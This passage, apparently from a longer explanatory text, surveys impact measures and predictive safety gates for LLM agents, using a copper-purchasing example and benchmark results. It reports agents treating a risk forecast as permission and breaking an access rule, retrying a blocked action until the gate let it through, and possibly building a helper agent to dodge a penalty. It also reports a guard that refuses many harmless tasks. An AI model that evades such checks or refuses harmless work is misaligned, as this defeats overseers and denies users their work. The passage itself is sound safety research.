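Hamlen and colleagues illustrate the last option with a file whose existence must stay secret. No monitor can enforce this exactly, because that would require determining how the program would behave if the file weren't there. But a tool can rewrite the program so that every directory listing leaves the file out. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and the others can't react to it. Similarly, the company could avoid telling the agent how much copper it plans to buy. The wording of the enquiries then couldn't reveal the amount, though traders could still count the enquiries.

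Undecidability rarely stops a company from predicting an outcome. It rules out a checker that is always right about arbitrary code, but a gate only has to be right often enough about the actions one agent proposes. In the copper example, nobody has a good model of the traders, which is a bigger obstacle than undecidability.

### Penalising change by any route

Earlier AI safety researchers tried to avoid predicting particular harms. An *impact measure* lowers an agent's reward when the agent changes the world too much. The penalty depends on the change and not on which action caused it, so the agent gains nothing by switching to another action that causes the same change.

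Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed *relative reachability* in 2018. The agent pays a penalty for making situations harder to reach than they would be under a *baseline*, such as doing nothing. Let $R(s;x)$ measure how easily the agent can get from situation $s$ to situation $x$. It equals $\gamma^n$ if the journey takes $n$ steps, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, and zero if the journey is impossible. If $s$ is the actual situation, $s'$ the baseline and $S$ the set of all situations, the penalty is

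$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr).$$

The agent then maximizes its ordinary reward minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets how much the penalty counts.

Suppose the purchasing agent can leave things as they are, place an order it can cancel, or place one it can't. Placing or cancelling an order takes one step, and $\gamma=0.9$.

| Situation after the action | Reach "no order" | Reach "refundable order" | Reach "final order" | Penalty |
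|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Refundable order | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Final order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

If the final order is cheaper and earns a reward of 1, while the refundable one earns 0.9, an agent with no penalty chooses the final order. With a penalty at $\beta=1$, the final order is worth 0.37 and the refundable one 0.84, so the agent chooses the refundable one. The penalty is the same whether the agent pays by transfer or by card.

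Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation* in 2019. It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$, its adjusted reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

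Suppose the two other goals are having cash at the end of the month and being able to buy steel, and that each scores 10 if the agent does nothing. A refundable order reduces both to 9, so with $\lambda=1$ the penalty is $2/20=0.1$. A final order reduces them to 0 and 2, for a penalty of $18/20=0.9$. Getting access to a second bank account might raise both to 15, for a penalty of $10/20=0.5$, because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, wouldn't penalise the second account.

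In small grid worlds, Turner and his co-authors found that even randomly generated goals could prevent side effects, so designers may not have to list everything they value. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli reported similar success with a single random goal in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life.

The choice of baseline turned out to matter a great deal. Krakovna and colleagues' examples show how each can go wrong.

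| Baseline | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | Take a dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it, because eating it would change the world |
| The world if the agent had never acted | Save a vase from falling off a belt, collect the reward, then put it back to fall |
| Doing nothing at this moment | Open a door to go out and leave it open, although the wind will knock over a vase |

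If the measure extends far enough into the future, it penalizes the agent in the last row for opening the door, but then gives the agent no credit for closing the door. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried a different approach, which rewards an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks.

Other objections have proved harder to answer. The agent does the damage anyway if the penalty is too small, and does nothing if it is too large. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might build a second agent to do the work while its own options stay the same. A measure of reachability also doesn't capture the leak of a secret unless its description of the world includes who knows what, and in that case nearly every email is an irreversible change.

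Impact measures also still require a model of consequences, since $R$ and $Q_i$ are themselves predictions. They replace only the definition of the outcome. That could help a company that can't specify the outcome it wants to avoid, but this company knows exactly which price it wants to keep down.

### Asking a language model what will happen

Newer systems use a language model to predict the consequences of actions. In one example, an agent asked to get a software project running upgrades the computer's main copy of Python. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and fixing them may require reinstalling the system. A guard that looks only at the current screen would probably approve the upgrade.

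In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a guard to catch such cases. Before each action, a language model receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the agent's plan, its recent steps and a list of safety policies. The model predicts how the screen will change, and then whether the action will help the task, create obstacles or do something irreversible. It doesn't simulate the later steps one by one, because errors would build up. The guard then lists the policies the action would violate and turns them into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent gets an explanation and has to revise both the action and its plan.

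Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks with GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers computer tasks that could go wrong, and WASP covers web pages that contain hostile instructions.

| Benchmark | Followed the policies, no guard | With SafePred | Completed the task, no guard | With SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 87% | 99% | 22% | 35% |
| WASP | 54.8% | 97.6% | 63.1% | 97.6% |

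On OS-Harm, the average time rose from 79 to 233 seconds, and the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) rose from about 133,000 to 248,000. Guards don't usually raise the completion rate. This one may have done so partly because it ran on a newer model, Qwen3-Max, and gave the agent advice about planning.

There is much less evidence on long-term harm. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks counted as long-term risks, and even without a guard, the agent followed the policies on 93.2% of them. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks. The reported completion rate for these tasks is 35%, which is hard to reconcile with the 25% implied by the other results.

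Many of the long-term harms could also be recognised from the action itself. In one case, the agent was about to type a made-up password into a command, and the guard told it to wait for a person to enter the real one. Recognising a bad habit like this takes less foresight than predicting how a market will react. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks contain few delayed or cumulative harms.

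### Do forecasts make agents safer?

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether forecasts are accurate and whether agents use them. They used seven models, four of which also acted as agents. The agents did office-style digital tasks in one environment and simulated household tasks in another, under three arrangements. In the first, they had no forecasts. In the second, they could ask for a forecast and ignore it. In the third, a gate blocked any action whose predicted risk was too high until the agent revised it.

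Each cell below gives the results in that order: no forecast, optional forecast, gate.

| Agent | Digital tasks: safety score | Digital tasks: completion score | Household tasks: confirmed safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 73.4, 85.1 | 83.6, 84.4, 82.4 | 23%, 24%, 22% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 70.1, 72.2 | 88.1, 88.2, 88.2 | 20%, 20%, 33% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 62.5, 74.5 | 85.7, 84.2, 77.3 | 28%, 29%, 21% |
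| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 75.1, 78.3 | 89.8, 83.3, 85.2 | 28%, 22%, 26% |

Using prediction more didn't consistently make the agents safer. Optional forecasts made two of the four agents less safe on digital tasks, and the gate helped only Gemini on household tasks. Still, the gate raised all four agents' safety scores on digital tasks by 3 to 10 points. That is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests, although GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra completed noticeably less work.

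With the gate, digital tasks took about 6.3 times as many tokens as they did without forecasts, and household tasks took 3.2 times as many. Much of this token use came from repeated forecasts and revised proposals.

Agents given the choice asked for a forecast in only 25 to 47% of digital tasks and at most 16% of household tasks. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after about nine forecasts in ten, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action to a safe one was never above 20%. Some agents treated a forecast as permission. One had prepared a compliance report and filed it after receiving a predicted risk of zero, which broke an access rule.

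To test accuracy, Zhao and colleagues gave all seven models the beginnings of recorded runs and asked whether a later action would be risky. The models had to predict up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household ones. Several missed many more risks when predicting beyond the current action, though not every model's performance declined steadily with distance.

Overall accuracy hid much of this, because most actions are harmless. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and a model flags ten of them and nothing else, it is right 96% of the time but misses 80% of the risks. Anyone choosing a predictor for a gate should therefore check what share of the risks it catches.

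The test was also hard because the models had to predict what the agent would do next as well as whether it would be harmful. A gate on the last step before an outcome can check each action as it comes, without predicting later ones. Judging the copper enquiries does require predicting later actions, so the forecasts are weakest for the outcomes that depend on them most.

Zhao and colleagues then corrupted the forecasts that the gate sent to agents on digital tasks. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that safety can improve without agents using the content of a forecast.

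The predictions may still have been useful. Four of the five corruptions changed the text but kept the judgement of whether the action was risky, so the gate still had a sound basis for blocking. This is fairly good news for a company that wants to hold actions for staff review, because such a gate doesn't depend on the agent understanding the explanation.

The fifth corruption reversed the judgement, so the gate tended to block harmless actions and allow risky ones. Gemini then scored a perfect 100 for safety and 4.7 for completion. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

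In a further test, the researchers replaced the forecast with a trial of the action in a separate copy of the environment. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, and it completed slightly more work. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores stayed about the same. A trial shows what one action does, but the agent can still go wrong later.

A gate can also fail if it keeps no record of why it blocked an action, because an agent can repeat the request until the gate allows it. In one household simulation, an agent wanted to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and recommended switching the strip off, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the gate allowed the action, although the strip was still live. A capable agent that tries many routes also has more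 chances to find one whose risk the model underestimates.

### Holding an action instead of refusing it

A predictive gate will raise many false alarms, and how much harm they do depends on what the gate does after an alarm. *SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for agents that operate mobile phones. The guard predicts the screen that would follow each proposed action and ends the task if the result looks unsafe. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, its model was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 83.2% for people.

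SeerGuard's published scores imply that it cut the share of high-risk tasks that three agents carried out from 37–46% to 13–16%, but raised the share of low-risk tasks refused from almost none to 17–26%. Many users would switch off a guard that refused a fifth of their harmless requests. If SeerGuard had held those tasks for a person to check, most could have gone ahead later.

A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a harmful action costs the company $50,000, refusing a harmless one costs $2,000 in lost business, and holding any action costs $40 in waiting and reviewers' time. Staff catch 90% of the harmful actions they review and release all the harmless ones. If the probability of harm is $p$, the expected costs in dollars are:

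| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let the action go ahead | $50{,}000p$ |
| Hold it for review | $40+5{,}000p$ |
| Refuse it | $2{,}000(1-p)$ |

Holding an action is better than letting it go once $p$ is above 0.09%, while refusing it is better than letting it go only above 3.8%. At these thresholds, about 1,100 false alarms are acceptable for each harmful action if the company holds, but only about 25 if it refuses. When the company can do either, it should refuse rather than hold only if $p$ is above 28%. These figures assume that reviewers can keep up with everything the gate holds.

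*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard with all three responses. The guard uses a small neural network instead of asking a language model to reason about each action. The network keeps a compact summary of the run, updates it at every step, and uses it to calculate one score for immediate danger and another for risk that has been building up. A high immediate score blocks the action, while a high combined score puts it on hold.

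DreamGuard sets its thresholds from runs known to be safe. It records the highest score in each of $n$ safe runs, sorts these from lowest to highest, and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. With 99 safe runs and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the 95th score. New safe runs should then set off an alarm about 5% of the time, provided they resemble the old ones. Lin and colleagues allow fewer false alarms for blocking than for holding, which fits the costs above.

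DreamGuard was trained on runs from one benchmark. On other runs from that benchmark, it caught 96.3% of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms on 3.7% of the safe ones. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 27 test runs of each kind. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, it caught 76.9% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 29.4% of safe ones, so a company would have to recalibrate the guard on its own agents' work. Each check took about 25 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough to check every action.

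Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred, which flagged 37% of the unsafe runs on the first benchmark and wrongly flagged 44% of the safe ones, far worse than its original results. The runs were recordings, so SafePred could not steer the agent towards safer actions, and the testers had built a rival system. Even so, the gap is a good reason to test any predictive guard on new tasks before relying on it.

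### Which outcomes a gate can handle

| Outcome | Example | How the company finds out | Last step it controls | Practical gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in a system it owns | Money leaves an account | From an exact record | Just before the outcome | Hold the change itself |
| Physical but observable | A cold store gets too warm | From sensors | Usually a machine's controls | Act on early readings |
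| Diffuse | Prices move, a secret spreads, opinions change | Late, indirectly or never | Perhaps days earlier | Limit a substitute, and hold risky actions |

Recorded outcomes need the least prediction, because the company can put the change itself on hold. Prediction is useful mainly where the harm comes later. For example, if an agent deletes old logs to free up space, people may not notice until an auditor asks for them.

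A sensor and a simple calculation will predict many physical outcomes better than a language model. Suppose food in a cold store spoils above 8°C, staff need six hours to respond, and the store warms by half a degree an hour when the cooling is off. An alarm at 5°C gives them exactly six hours. The alarm works whether the agent turned off the cooling, changed its setting or left a door open.

In general, if the limit is $L$, the response time is $R$, and $v$ is the fastest change that any route can cause, the alarm has to sound at

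$$x^*=L-vR.$$

If the agent can also run a heater that warms the store by 4°C an hour, the food reaches 8°C only 45 minutes after the alarm at 5°C. The formula now gives an alarm level of −16°C, which is useless in a store that normally sits at 3°C. The company has to restrict the heater, because watching the outcome doesn't help if one route is too fast for the staff to respond. Some physical outcomes, such as an explosion, give no early reading at all, so the company has to put the gate on the controls.

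Diffuse outcomes are much harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues' predictors had trouble predicting a few actions ahead in a simulated environment, and the copper price depends on days of decisions by strangers. None of these guards has been shown to predict a market or a change of opinion. Measuring the outcome afterwards may not help much either, since the price could have risen for other reasons.

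Holding the action also helps less, because staff have to make the same difficult prediction. If they recognise only 10% of the harmful enquiries, holding is the best response in the earlier calculation only when the probability of harm is between 0.8% and 4.2%. The company should let the enquiry go ahead below that range and refuse it above.

The company will usually do better to limit something it can count, such as the number of copper enquiries each week or the number of people who receive a message. An agent might still reveal the plan in a single careless email, so the limit reduces the risk but doesn't cover every route.

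Sometimes the company can turn part of a diffuse outcome into a recorded one. If it keeps the size of the copper order in a single document and logs everyone who opens it, it can define, detect and hold the outcome "someone outside the team opened the document". The log won't show what permitted readers say in conversation.
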